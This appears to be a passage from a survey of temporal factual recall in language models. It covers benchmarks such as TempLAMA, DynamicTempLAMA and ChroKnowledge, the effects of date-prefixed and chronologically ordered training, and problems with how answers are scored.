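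- *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* asks each question with a year, with the word "recently", and with no reference to time at all. Comparing the versions shows how much the stated year adds, although a year can also help simply by making the question more specific.

### DynamicTempLAMA: the same models marked in three ways

The clearest example of how much the choice of marking can change the results is *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift*, a study of masked models from 2019 to 2022. Margatina, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied when a model's knowledge goes out of date. They extended TempLAMA into DynamicTempLAMA and published code that can rebuild it for any period.

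They kept TempLAMA's nine relations and added seven, such as citizenship and profession. They collected facts from 2019 to mid-2022 and divided them by quarter instead of year, which makes changes of club easier to handle. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", the accepted answer is Juventus in the second quarter of 2021, either Juventus or Manchester United in the third, and Manchester United in the fourth.

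Unlike TempLAMA's questions, these don't give the model a date. Instead, Margatina and colleagues tested eleven versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained further on Twitter posts, each up to the end of a different quarter, from the last quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2022. So the test shows whether a model trained up to a certain quarter has that quarter's answers, but not whether it can give the answer for 2012 or for 2019 on request.

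#### Almost nothing changes in three months

Margatina and colleagues compared each quarter with the one before and sorted the facts into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. Unchanged facts test whether a model retains what it knew, and updated and new facts test whether it has learned what has happened since. Deleted facts are harder to interpret, because it's often unclear why a fact disappeared from Wikidata.

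The numbers per quarter, over the thirteen quarters from the second of 2019, were as follows:

| | Answers of one token | Answers of up to five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 450–496 | 8,417–9,037 |
| Unchanged | 91.1–99.2% | 90.2–98.5% |
| Updated | 0–3 questions | 56–296 questions |
| New | 2–15 questions | 34–273 questions |
| Deleted | 2–36 questions | 40–430 questions |

(One passage in the paper swaps the shares of updated and unchanged facts, but the full counts in its appendix leave no doubt that unchanged facts dominate.)

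The subjects were chosen because their answers change, but few answers change within any given three months. A model can therefore get a high overall score with last year's answers, much as a model that ignores the year can on TempLAMA. The one-token column excludes questions with longer answers, which are about 95% of the total. That leaves only 18 updated facts across all thirteen quarters, too few to measure how well a model keeps up with the world.

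#### Three markings, three pictures

The first marking method was LAMA's, in which the model fills one blank with one token. Under it, all eleven models scored about the same. Margatina and colleagues attributed this to the lack of changed facts and took it as a good sign that the models had retained their knowledge.

One-token answers can also understate what a model knows. Margatina and colleagues asked for the surname of the British prime minister so that the answer would fit in one token. The model trained up to 2019 answered "Boris", the right person's first name, so it gets no credit.

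The second marking allowed longer answers. The researchers put between one and five blanks into the sentence, had the model fill them from left to right, and compared the results with the accepted answers using F1 and other measures of similarity. With this marking, the later models did gradually better, as expected of models that had seen more recent text. On the updated facts, models often did best on the quarter in which their training ended and worse on the next one. The results varied a lot between models, though, and Margatina and colleagues did not see a clear overall pattern.

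The third marking used pseudo-log-likelihood, where lower is better. The newest model scored best, at about 21, and the oldest scored worst, at about 34 to 35. The models in between did not improve steadily, as those trained up to the end of 2020 and the start of 2021 did worse than the ones just before them.

This third score may have little to do with dated facts. Each model's score hardly changed from one quarter's questions to another's. On questions about the last quarter of 2019, the model trained up to the end of that quarter scored 34.4, and the one trained up to mid-2022 did better, scoring 21.4. Learning what happened in 2022 can't explain so large an improvement on questions about 2019. More likely, the later model had become better at predicting sentences of this kind.

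Margatina and colleagues give the example of the American footballer Alex Morgan, who played for both Orlando Pride and the United States women's national soccer team in the last quarter of 2021. The model's average score was 307.3 for the club and 1.6 for the national team, whose name has seven tokens and so was too long for the other two markings. They take these scores to mean that the model was far more confident in the national team. But a long, predictable name will get a good average almost regardless of who plays for the team, for the reasons that Wiland and colleagues give.

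In the other example, Mario Draghi replaced Giuseppe Conte as Italy's prime minister in early 2021. Draghi's score improved from 33.3 in the models trained up to the end of 2020 to 22.7 in those trained up to the first quarter of 2021, so the newer models did reflect the change. Yet Conte's score stayed between 3.5 and 3.8 in all the models tested, including one trained up to the third quarter of 2021. Comparing the two names would therefore suggest that every model still identified Conte as prime minister. Margatina and colleagues warn that word frequency can obscure factual knowledge here, so it's safer to follow one name across models than to compare two names within one.

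### Should a model practise on sample questions first?

Margatina and colleagues tested their models without first training them on questions of the same type. They deliberately departed from the method of Dhingra and colleagues, who trained their models on some of TempLAMA's questions before testing them on the rest.

Models can score much higher after training on sample questions. A T5 model already trained to fill in names and dates from Wikipedia had an F1 of 5.4 on TempLAMA's questions for 2010 to 2018, and 17.8 after 5,000 steps of training on sample questions. On the questions for 2019 and 2020, its F1 rose from 4.3 to 15.3.

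Dhingra and colleagues meant the sample questions to teach the model the form of the answers, not the answers themselves. Training on them lowered the model's F1 on names and dates hidden in news articles from 20.2 to 15.2, which suggests that the training mostly adapted the model to one type of question and did not add to its general knowledge.

The gain of 12.4 points still isn't a clean measure of knowledge that the model had all along. Part of it may come from the marking. If a model learns to write "F.C." after a club's name, its mark for "Liverpool" rises from 0.67 to 1, but its mark for a wrong answer like "Everton" also rises from 0 to 0.5. The model may also have learned which clubs and parties are good guesses. We can't separate these effects using Dhingra and colleagues' scores.

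Margatina and colleagues think it makes little sense to retrain a model to find out what it can already do. The set of sample questions is small, so the training may be unstable or overfit (fit the samples too closely to carry over to other questions). They consider the biases that training introduces the most serious problem, especially in a test about time. They don't explain how these biases would arise, but sample questions about 2010 to 2018 contain dated facts, which could push a model towards the people and clubs that were prominent in those years.

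I think the objection is stronger against the absolute scores than against the comparisons. If two models get the same sample questions, the one that scores higher has probably learned more from its other training text. But a figure such as 17.8 describes a model after practice and shouldn't be compared with the score of a model that had none. Margatina and colleagues acknowledge that testing without practice has a drawback too, because a model used to Twitter posts may fail on a stiff template sentence even if it knows the fact.

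Later work has largely avoided the choice by putting worked examples in the prompt, which shows the model the format without changing its weights. The examples in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* have so little in common with the test question that they can teach little beyond the form of the answer. Wallat and colleagues gave their models no examples and relied on markers that can recognise a right answer in different words. *BEAR* avoids the problem because its models only have to score complete statements, not write a name in the expected form.

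### Why one wording gives only a lower bound

The wording of a question still affects the score when the prompt includes worked examples. A right answer shows that the model has the fact, but Petroni and colleagues noted of LAMA that a wrong one may only mean the template didn't suit the model. Adding more wordings and counting a fact as known if any of them works can only raise the score, so the score from a single wording is a lower bound on how many facts the model knows.

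Zhao and colleagues' experiments show how large the gap can be, because they knew that their models had been trained on the facts. They trained three versions of RoBERTa on about 20,000 statements of the form "[person] held the position of [office] from [year] to [year]". Then they asked which office the person held in a year between those two dates, once with the familiar phrase "held the position of" and once with "served as". Top-1 accuracy changed as follows:

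| Version of RoBERTa | "held the position of" | "served as" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, with ordinary language training beforehand | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| 6 layers, with ordinary language training beforehand | 41.1% | 22.4% |
| 12 layers, with no earlier training | 41.5% | 1.3% |

The last model had learned its sentences almost by rote. It did better than the other two on the first wording, but judged by the second wording alone, it would seem to know almost nothing. These are small models from 2022, and larger models trained on far more text probably depend less on exact phrasing.

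The lower-bound argument assumes that a right answer shows knowledge, which can fail for dated facts. A model that always answers "Real Madrid" gives nine right answers about Ronaldo without knowing when he played there. Token-level F1 makes the problem worse by giving marks to wrong names. A score of 82% on Ronaldo is a lower bound on how often the model can name an accepted club, but it doesn't measure whether the model knows which club he played for in which year. To get a lower bound on that knowledge, a tester has to mark whole names and count only facts for which the model's answer changes correctly with the year.

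## Why do models blur facts from different years, and does dated training text help?

Most sentences in a language model's training text don't include a date for the facts they state. In the news articles that Dhingra and colleagues used for training, only about 3.9% of sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. A match report from 2012 might describe Ronaldo scoring for Real Madrid, and one from 2019 might describe him scoring for Juventus, but such reports often don't mention the year. Standard training also ignores publication dates, so a model can train on many reports about both clubs without learning which one he played for in 2012.

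### Averaging, forgetting and misplaced confidence

Dhingra and colleagues describe three problems that can result.

Averaging happens when the training text contains conflicting statements from different years and no dates to separate them. The model then spreads its confidence over several answers. For a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, the best that a model can do without the year is to mix the answers $o$ from all years $t$, weighted by how much of the text about this fact comes from each year:

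$$p(o\mid s,r)=\sum_{t}p(t\mid s,r)\,p(o\mid s,r,t)$$

Suppose the training text covers eight years of Ronaldo at Real Madrid and two at Juventus, with the same number of sentences from each year. A model that fits this text perfectly gives Real Madrid 80% and Juventus 20%, whichever year the question is about. If a club changes its coach every season, the model gives no coach's name a high probability.

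Forgetting comes from uneven coverage of different periods. The web holds more documents from recent years than from earlier ones, partly because people update old pages and partly because they now publish more. A fact that held only in a thinly covered period may appear too rarely for the model to memorize it. Dhingra and colleagues also use "forgetting" for the loss of older facts when a model trains further on new text.

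The third problem is poor calibration about the future. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how likely it is to be right. People often ask a model about years after its training cutoff, and sometimes a guess is reasonable. A model should be confident that Alaska will have the same capital in twenty years, but unsure who its governor will be, since that's nearly impossible to predict.

### Three ways to train T5 on the news

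In 2021, Dhingra and colleagues tested whether dates in the training text help models separate facts from different years. Their models are now outdated, and the largest has only 11 billion parameters, but the design is simple and the results bear directly on TempLAMA.

They sampled a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2020, split them into sentences, and hid names and dates for the model to fill in. Only the articles up to 2018 went into training. They kept 2019 and 2020 as unseen years, because T5's original web text ended in April 2019. Starting from T5, they trained three versions for 300,000 further steps, mixing in a few sample questions from TempLAMA:

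- *Uniform* is one model trained on all nine years in shuffled order, without dates.
- *Yearly* is a set of nine models, one for each year. A question about 2014 goes to the 2014 model, and a question about 2019 or 2020 goes to the 2018 model.
- *Temporal* is one model trained on the same text as Uniform, but with a prefix such as "year: 2014" in front of every sentence. Test questions carry the same kind of prefix.

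The table below shows token-level F1 scores out of 100. The first row is for a T5 model that had some training on sample questions but none on the news articles.

| Model | Parameters | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with practice only | 737 million | 17.8 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 15.7 |
| Uniform | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
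| Yearly | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Temporal | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

Training on news articles improved scores far more than adding their dates. On TempLAMA's questions for 2010 to 2018, the articles added 10.3 points and the date prefix another 1.5, which is equivalent to about one more fully correct answer in every 67 questions. Using nine separate models instead of the prefix added only 0.4 points, at nine times the size. Uniform apparently got its test questions without a year as well, so its 28.1 is what a model could score without being told which year a question was about. Temporal was given the year of every question and scored only slightly better.

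The prefix helped a little more on the unseen years, where Temporal was 2.4 points ahead of Uniform. No model could give the new answer when a fact had changed after its training ended, so Temporal's lead came from facts that had stayed the same.

#### A date prefix and a bigger model

The benefit of the prefix depended on the size of the model. These are the TempLAMA scores averaged over all eleven years:

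| Size of T5 | Uniform | Temporal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (110 million) | 20.7 | 20.5 | −0.2 |
| Large (737 million) | 26.6 | 28.2 | +1.6 |
| XXL (11 billion) | 28.4 | 30.5 | +2.1 |

A 1.6-point gain looks more substantial when compared with the effect of model size. The Large model trained with dates came within 0.2 points of an undated model with about fifteen times as many parameters, and adding the date prefix takes almost no extra computation. The smallest model did not improve, perhaps because it had little room to store several answers for one subject.

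Dhingra and colleagues also extended the training text back to 2004. Uniform improved by 6.3 points and Temporal by 5.2 at predicting names and dates hidden in news from 2004 to 2009, which shows how much the models had lacked about years their training text didn't cover. Their scores for 2010 to 2018 fell slightly, by 0.8 and 1.0 points. Dhingra and colleagues concluded that a model should be larger when its training text covers a longer period, since it has more to memorize.

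#### What the wrong answers look like

When Uniform is wrong, it often gives the name that was most prominent in the news over the whole period. It answered Michael Bloomberg when asked who headed New York City's government in 2016, though he had left office at the end of 2013. Temporal correctly answered Bill de Blasio. Uniform also made two errors about Theresa May. It named her as head of the UK government in 2011, when David Cameron held that office, and gave her position in 2014 as prime minister, when she was Home Secretary. Temporal got both right.

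Dhingra and colleagues interpret these errors as averaging. That is plausible, but they picked the examples from questions that Temporal got right and Uniform got wrong, so the examples don't show how often the reverse happened.

### How far a model's knowledge reaches from its training year

When the nine one-year models also answered questions from years other than their training year, F1 fell quickly for both earlier and later years, and it fell further for later ones. This makes sense because an article from 2014 can include facts from 2012 but not transfers from 2016.

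All nine models had some exposure to later years, though, because they started from T5, which had already been trained on web text up to 2019. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) raises this objection to adapting existing models to a past year, and instead pre-trains a series of models, each only on text up to a given date. If anything, the exposure should have helped the early models with later years, so the real difference between performance on earlier and later years may be larger than measured.

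*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found the same asymmetry in ordinary web text. It reports that models do steadily worse as the gap between training and test text grows, and that training on the past and testing on the future hurts performance more than the reverse. That result concerns text in general, not dated facts, but it makes it less likely that the T5 result was a quirk of one model or one news collection.

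#### Short-lived and long-lived facts

A model's accuracy depends on how long an answer stays right as well as when it was right. On TempLAMA, Uniform did better than the one-year models on questions whose answer held for many years, but worse on questions whose answer held for less than five years.

Averaging would produce this pattern. In text pooled from nine years, a club where a player spent two seasons is mixed in with his other clubs, and the one where he stayed longest gets the most mentions. A model trained on a single year sees little of this mixing, but it also sees fewer mentions of any long-standing fact. Temporal fell between the two, which gave it the best overall score. The prefix would therefore probably look more useful on a test with more short-lived facts. Results on the news sentences support this, since Yearly scored highest on them for 2010 to 2018, and Dhingra and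 colleagues note that news is much more likely than TempLAMA to describe short-lived facts.

### Confidence about years to come

All of the models predicted text from unseen years less well, but by different amounts. Dhingra and colleagues measured perplexity (lower is better) on news from 2010 to 2018, then on news from 2019 and 2020. Perplexity rose from 11.68 to 14.37 for Uniform, from 11.33 to 13.58 for Temporal, and from 13.62 to 23.30 for Yearly, which had only its 2018 model for the new years. For predicting text, training on nine years of news seems to work better than training on only the most recent year.

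They then ran two tests of whether the models became less confident when they should. In one, they took the TempLAMA questions that a model got right for 2018 and changed the stated year to each year from 2019 to 2029. All the models gave the 2018 answer a steadily lower probability as the year advanced. Temporal's confidence fell faster when the answer had already changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, which is sensible because a post that has changed holders before is likely to do so again.

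The other test used 86 handwritten queries about the future, such as "In 2022, the Space Needle will be in ___" and "In 2022, the NBA All-Star Game will be in ___". Every answer was either one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries, so the researchers could compute the entropy of the model's prediction over the whole list:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c)$$

$p(c)$ is the probability the model gives to city or country $c$. Entropy is zero if the model puts all the probability on one place, and highest if it considers all places equally likely. The T5 model given only practice had low entropy for every kind of query and every year, so it was confidently wrong about much of the future. Uniform and Temporal both became less certain about later years, and were least certain about the things that change most often. For things that change rarely or never, Temporal's entropy stayed almost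 flat until 2022 and then started rising, although the location of a landmark like the Space Needle should be just as certain after 2022.

This is weak evidence for good calibration. The researchers chose the 86 queries by hand and warn that the set is probably biased. Entropy depends on how many places could plausibly host an event as well as on how sure the model is. The tests show only that confidence fell in a sensible order. Neither compares the model's confidence with how often it was right, which is what calibration means.

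### Adding one new year

The simplest way to update an outdated model is to train it further on new text alone, but it then loses older facts. Dhingra and colleagues instead mixed new and old text, drawing each training example from 2019 with probability $\alpha$ and from 2010 to 2018 otherwise.

At every value of $\alpha$, Uniform got better on 2019 and worse on the earlier years. Temporal also learned the new year, but lost very little on the old ones when $\alpha$ was at most 0.6. After 10,000 extra steps with half the examples from 2019, it performed as well as a dated model trained for 300,000 steps on all ten years. The prefix probably helps because the model can learn a sentence marked "year: 2019" without displacing what it learned under "year: 2015".

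This means the update takes little computing but still needs the old articles. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and much larger test of continual updating, built from 114 successive collections of web pages by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its results support the need for old data, since replaying it was crucial for keeping a model's performance on general web text, though less so for specific domains.

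### Why a publication date is only a rough guide

An article's date shows when it was written, which may not be when its facts held. An article from 2014 may describe a 1998 final or an election planned for 2016, but the prefix labels all of it "year: 2014". Only 2.1% of the sentences in the news collection included the year their article was published. Dhingra and colleagues think that much of what Uniform learned came from the few sentences with explicit years, and that the prefix gave the other 96% an approximate date. Some of those dates will be wrong, which may be one reason the gains were small.

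Web pages are even harder to date, since large training sets often record only when a crawler collected the page. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?* that each year's collection also contains older pages that are still online. For example, a 2020 crawl may well include a 2008 fan page that lists Ronaldo as a Manchester United player.

A crawl date is much more reliable as an upper limit, because a page collected in 2015 can't report a transfer that happened in 2016. Several recent projects use crawl dates this way to keep later facts out of a model, without trying to date each fact.

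### LAMA-TK: statements that carry their own dates

In 2022, Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of rough dates by writing the validity period into every training sentence. Their dataset, LAMA-TK, contains sentences like "Giannis Antetokounmpo played for Filathlitikos B.C. from 2011 to 2013". They collected about 639,000 facts from Wikidata and the data behind CronQuestions, then hid the subject, object, start year and end year in turn, which gave 2.48 million statements with a blank. They trained small versions of RoBERTa and gave every name its own vocabulary entry, so that a long name could fill a blank as easily as a short one.

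The models were tested on the same statements they were trained on, so the scores measure how much a model can store, not what it learns from ordinary text. The 6-layer model got 76% of the 2.48 million statements right with its first answer. A 12-layer model trained from scratch got 86%, more than the 12-layer model first trained on ordinary text.

About 15% of the statements had several right answers, and Zhao and colleagues call these conflicting. The pretrained 12-layer model got 97.0% of the single-answer statements right when the training set left out the conflicting ones, and 84.4% when it included them. So the conflicting facts made it harder for the model to memorize unrelated facts.

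This conflict differs from the one between Ronaldo's two clubs. The sentences already state the years, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for ___ from 2018 to 2021" has one answer. Dates can't remove the remaining conflict, which is between answers that are right at the same time. Conflict may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because leaving out these statements may also have made the training set smaller, and accuracy fell gradually as the researchers added more of them.

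#### Asking for the date itself

The same researchers also tested whether models could date facts they had memorized. They trained the models on 200,000 statements about people in office, half with the start year hidden and half with the end year hidden, until the models got 99% right. Then they asked for the years in new words, such as "Barack Obama was elected president of the United States in ___" and "Barack Obama resigned from president of the United States in ___".

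The pretrained 12-layer model ranked the right year first only 12.3% of the time, and the 6-layer one 18.9%. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the models had relied on the other date in the sentence. In training, the sentence with 2009 hidden always contained 2017, so a model could learn to infer one year from the other. The new questions contain no other year.

To check this, they deleted the other date from some of the training sentences:

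| Share of training sentences with the other date deleted | Right year ranked first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 37.7% |
| 100% | 48.8% |

The large gain supports their explanation. But always deleting the other date also breaks the link between the start and end of a term, so the model can no longer handle someone like Shinzo Abe, who was prime minister of Japan from 2006 to 2007 and again from 2012 to 2020. Even the best version missed half the years it had memorized. The change of wording probably explains part of that, since these models were generally sensitive to phrasing.

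### One model for each period, since 2025

Researchers have since returned to the idea behind Yearly, but they now train the models from scratch, so that no later text leaks in. *TiMoE* (2025) trained six models with 480 million parameters each on successive two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about year $t$, it drops every model whose text is later than $t$ and mixes the predictions of the others:

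$$P(\text{next token})=\sum_{k\le t}\lambda_k\,P_k(\text{next token})$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1. In the simplest version they are all equal, and in the better versions a small added network sets them for each question. The answer to a question about 2019 can also use information in models from earlier periods, which is not possible with Yearly.

On *TiMoE*'s own questions about changing facts, its better versions scored about 3% higher than ordinary 3-billion-parameter models that got the year in the prompt. *TiMoE* contrasts the 480 million parameters in each of its models with those 3 billion, but its six models together have about 2.9 billion, so for recent years the two sides are about the same size. Dividing the text gives each model less to learn from, and on eight general tests the best mixture averaged 0.496, against 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text.

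Two other projects train a whole model for each year. *DatedGPT* (2026) consists of twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. PIT-4B, from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), is a series of models with 4 billion parameters each. Economists, for example, can use such models to test forecasts on past data with a model that wasn't trained on the outcome. The PIT-4B model for 2024 averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, while Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 69.2%. On some of the tests the gap was very small. A strict date limit may reduce general ability, but these scores don't measure whether a model can recall the right club for a given year.

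### Training in the order in which things happened

A single model can also be trained on text in chronological order, without labels. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared two 6-billion-parameter models, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. One was trained in the usual shuffled order on pages collected from 2020 to 2024. The other was trained on pages collected from 2018 to 2025, one year after another, and the researchers saved a copy after each year.

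Their test, KairosQA, uses 7,167 subject-relation pairs from Wikidata whose answers changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses from four answers, and the wrong ones come mostly from neighbouring years. Guessing would give about 25% accuracy.

The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on those from 2024, even though its training text ran through 2024. Copies saved earlier in training showed nearly the same pattern, so more training made little difference. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts recur in each year's crawl, while the newest have had little time to spread. Dhingra and colleagues expected the opposite, that models would forget the distant past because their training text covers it thinly.

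The ordered model's knowledge was much more recent. It scored 38.6% on 2024 and 38.3% on 2025, but 34.1% on 2018 and 32.4% on 2020. Each yearly copy did best on the year just before its training text ended, so the effect isn't specific to 2024. The two models scored about the same on general language tests.

The ordered model also read pages from 2025, many of which would describe 2024, so some of its advantage on 2024 may come from that extra year of text. The repeated peak in the yearly copies makes it likely that order matters anyway. A score of 38.6% is also not high for a test on which guessing gets 25%. Popularity also mattered a lot. When the ordered model had to write its own answers about 2024, its F1 was about 0.4 (out of 1) for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half, even though the test includes only fairly popular subjects.

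Fabre and colleagues tried two ways to get the older facts back:

- They averaged the weights of the yearly copies, hoping to combine their strengths. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 29.7% on 2018 and 24.6% on 2024, which is worse than the final copy on both.
- They mixed educational pages from 2020 into the last stretch of training, half and half with new pages from 2025. This helped slightly with older years in the multiple-choice test, but not when the model had to write its answer, and it cost accuracy on 2021 to 2025.

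### Why the order decides whether a model learns the year

A controlled experiment in *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) helps explain these results. It uses biographies of at least 25,000 invented people for the years 2000 to 2024. Birthdays never change, fields of study change a few times, and employers change more often. A typical record begins "In 2010," and then names the person's university and employer. Zhao and Zhu trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on the same records in chronological or shuffled order, with and without the year at the front.

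When the dated records were shuffled, the model answered well for every year, even before it had finished its first pass through them. When they were in chronological order, it answered well for the period it had just been trained on but quickly forgot earlier ones, and this repeated on every pass. Every record began with its year in both cases, but only the model trained on shuffled records learned to use it.

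The explanation lies in how much the year helps the model to predict the answer. Training rewards a model for lowering its loss, the average of $-\log p$ for the right answer. The most that the year can lower it is

$$L_{\text{without year}}-L_{\text{with year}}=I(O;T\mid S,R)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the answer $O$ and the year $T$, given the subject $S$ and the relation $R$. It measures how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the answer in the stretch of text the model is currently processing.

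If a stretch of shuffled text has Ronaldo at Real Madrid in 80% of the sentences and at Juventus in 20%, the best loss without the year is $-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2\approx 0.50$. With the year it is 0, because the year determines the club. In chronological text, a stretch from 2012 contains only Real Madrid, so the loss can reach 0 without the year and the model gains nothing from using it. In Zhao and Zhu's ordered records, the measured benefit of the year was close to zero.

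Shuffling undated text therefore produces the averaging that Dhingra and colleagues describe, while shuffling dated text forces the model to tie each answer to its year.

#### Keeping the past and updating the present

Chronological training made models easier to update. They needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps than shuffled models to learn a corrected or new fact. Dates made shuffled models easier to update too. The largest one needed 118 steps to replace an answer when trained without years and 87.5 when trained with them. This fits the 2019 update of Temporal, which also took little training, although the size of the update was very different.

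Zhao and Zhu then combined the two orders by shuffling the older dated records and putting only the recent ones in chronological order. Of all the arrangements they tried, only this one did well on questions about both past years and the present. A model trained this way also needed 16% to 44% fewer steps for an update than one trained on the same records fully shuffled.

The biographies are much tidier than real text, since the year at the front of a record is always the year its facts held. The researchers also tried a similar mixture on Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model trained on ordinary text. After a short period of further training, its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and it needed 1.3 times fewer steps than the original model to learn a correction. The accuracy questions named no year and counted only the latest answer as right, so the 98% measures how current the model's knowledge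 was, not whether it could still place older facts in their years.

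## How well do newer and larger models answer when the year is stated?

Most of the models in the last section learned from text that researchers had dated or put in order for an experiment. General-purpose models learn from largely undated text and receive the year only as a word in the question.

### TempLAMA as a quiz

Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, tested six general-purpose models on TempLAMA. They turned its nine templates into ordinary questions, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo played for which team in 2020?" The largest model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on text up to June 2021. The other five were open models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The scores below are out of 100, and the last column comes from a version of BERT trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

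| Model | Parameters | Exact match | Token-level F1 | Contains the right name | Judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 16.3 | 30.7 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 3.8 | 16.4 | 15.1 | 28.2 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 11.0 | 19.0 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 4.6 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| OpenLLaMA | 7 billion | 3.5 | 12.7 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 3.0 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

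Alpaca's F1 is about half of text-davinci-003's, but the two models have nearly the same score in the last column. The models tended to write long answers, which lowers exact match and F1 even when the answer includes the right name. Containment avoids this problem and is probably the fairest comparison here. By that measure, even the largest model gave a right name for fewer than one question in four.

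The best T5 model that Dhingra and colleagues trained on dated text, with 11 billion parameters, had an F1 of 30.5 on TempLAMA, almost the same as text-davinci-003. But T5 had also been trained on sample questions, which taught it how to write the names, so it is hard to tell which model knew more.

The models did much better on famous events. Text-davinci-003's answers contained the right name for 66.8% of 1,000 questions about major events from 1987 to 2007. The model's score was 21.7% on ArchivalQA, which asks about small details in *New York Times* articles from the same years. That is about the same as its score on TempLAMA. So how well known a fact is seems to matter at least as much as its date.

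### Relative years, wrong years and no year

Wallat and colleagues also reworded the year in about 27,000 ArchivalQA questions. Alpaca and text-davinci-003 both answered 2021 when asked what year it was, so the researchers replaced phrases such as "in 2018" with "3 years ago". Scores fell by 23% to 30% for Alpaca and by 24% to 35% for text-davinci-003, depending on how answers were marked.

Both models could work out which year was four years before 2021 when asked directly, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. Wallat and colleagues suspect that the models match the year in the question to the same year in their training text. A phrase like "2 years ago" is of little use in training because its meaning depends on when someone wrote it.

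Replacing the years in 3,000 of these questions with random ones between 1900 and 2021 cut Alpaca's score by 40% and text-davinci-003's by 53%, so the models still got roughly half of their right answers when the date was meaningless. Alpaca lost only 10% when the stated year was three years off, and about a third when it was 20 years off. Scores were higher with no year than with the year in relative form.

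Many ArchivalQA questions describe a single event, so the right answer stays the same when the tester changes the year. These results therefore show less about facts that change over time, such as Ronaldo's club.

### Getting all fourteen years right

In *ChroKnowledge*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024) set a more demanding standard by requiring a model to be right in every year. They took facts from Wikidata for eight relations and the years 2010 to 2023. Of these, 8,330 changed during the period, 2.6 times on average, and 8,302 could have changed but did not. A typical query reads "In 2020, Donald Tusk, position held," and follows four completed examples in the same form. They ran each query five times with different examples and counted it as correct only if all five answers were right.

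A model "knows" a fact, in their terms, if it is correct for every year. They measured this on a tenth of the facts, with eleven models from 2023 and 2024. These are the results for six of them, without the special prompting method that the paper goes on to propose:

| Model | Changed facts known | Unchanged facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 28.5% |
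| Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.1% | 17.6% |

The gap between the columns is 6.5 to 8.8 points for all eleven models. A model would therefore probably have missed most of the facts it got wrong even if nothing had changed. The comparison is imperfect because the changed and unchanged facts are about different subjects, and one group may be better known.

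Llama 2 7B was marked right in all fourteen years for 12.9% of changing facts, which is surprising for such a small model. The marking may explain part of this. Park and colleagues accept an answer if a string-similarity score reaches 70 out of 100, and the score doesn't depend on word order and rises with shared words. "Manchester City F.C." scores about 85 against "Manchester United F.C.", so it would pass. Many answers that confuse successive posts with nearly the same title would also pass, although the model has to tell those posts apart to show that it knows the year.

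The answer key may also contain errors. Where Wikidata has no entry for a year, Park and colleagues fill in the last known object. Their example has Ronaldo at Manchester United in 2009 and Real Madrid in 2018, and fills in the years between as Manchester United, though he was at Real Madrid for all of them. Wikidata has the dates of that transfer, but a less complete entry could produce this kind of mistake.

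Another set comes from the US Code of Federal Regulations, with a blank in place of a phrase that was amended in some year. The gap between unchanged and changed passages was far wider on this set. Llama 3.1 70B answered 51.6% of the unchanged passages correctly but only 2.9% of the changed ones, which was still the best score on changed passages of any model. An amended regulation differs from the old version by a word or two, and little other text is likely to mention the change, so a model has much less to learn from than it does with a footballer's transfer.

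### Questions that need some date reasoning as well

Several other datasets state a time in the question but test more than recall. TimeQA has about 20,000 questions in each of its versions, built from Wikidata facts that crowd workers checked, and uses expressions such as "between", "before" and "after" as well as "in". TempReason has 13,823 test questions, including some that refer to another event instead of a year and some that are pure date arithmetic. These sizes come from a comparison in *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a study of Vietnamese questions described below. A closed-book score on either dataset reflects both memory and reasoning, as T5's score on CronQuestions did.

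Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) try to test these abilities separately in *EvolveBench*. Its 1,640 questions about 132 subjects cover five dimensions, one of which is recalling historical facts and placing them in time. Their main criticism is that all the models struggled when the text in the prompt came from the wrong time, which is not a closed-book problem.

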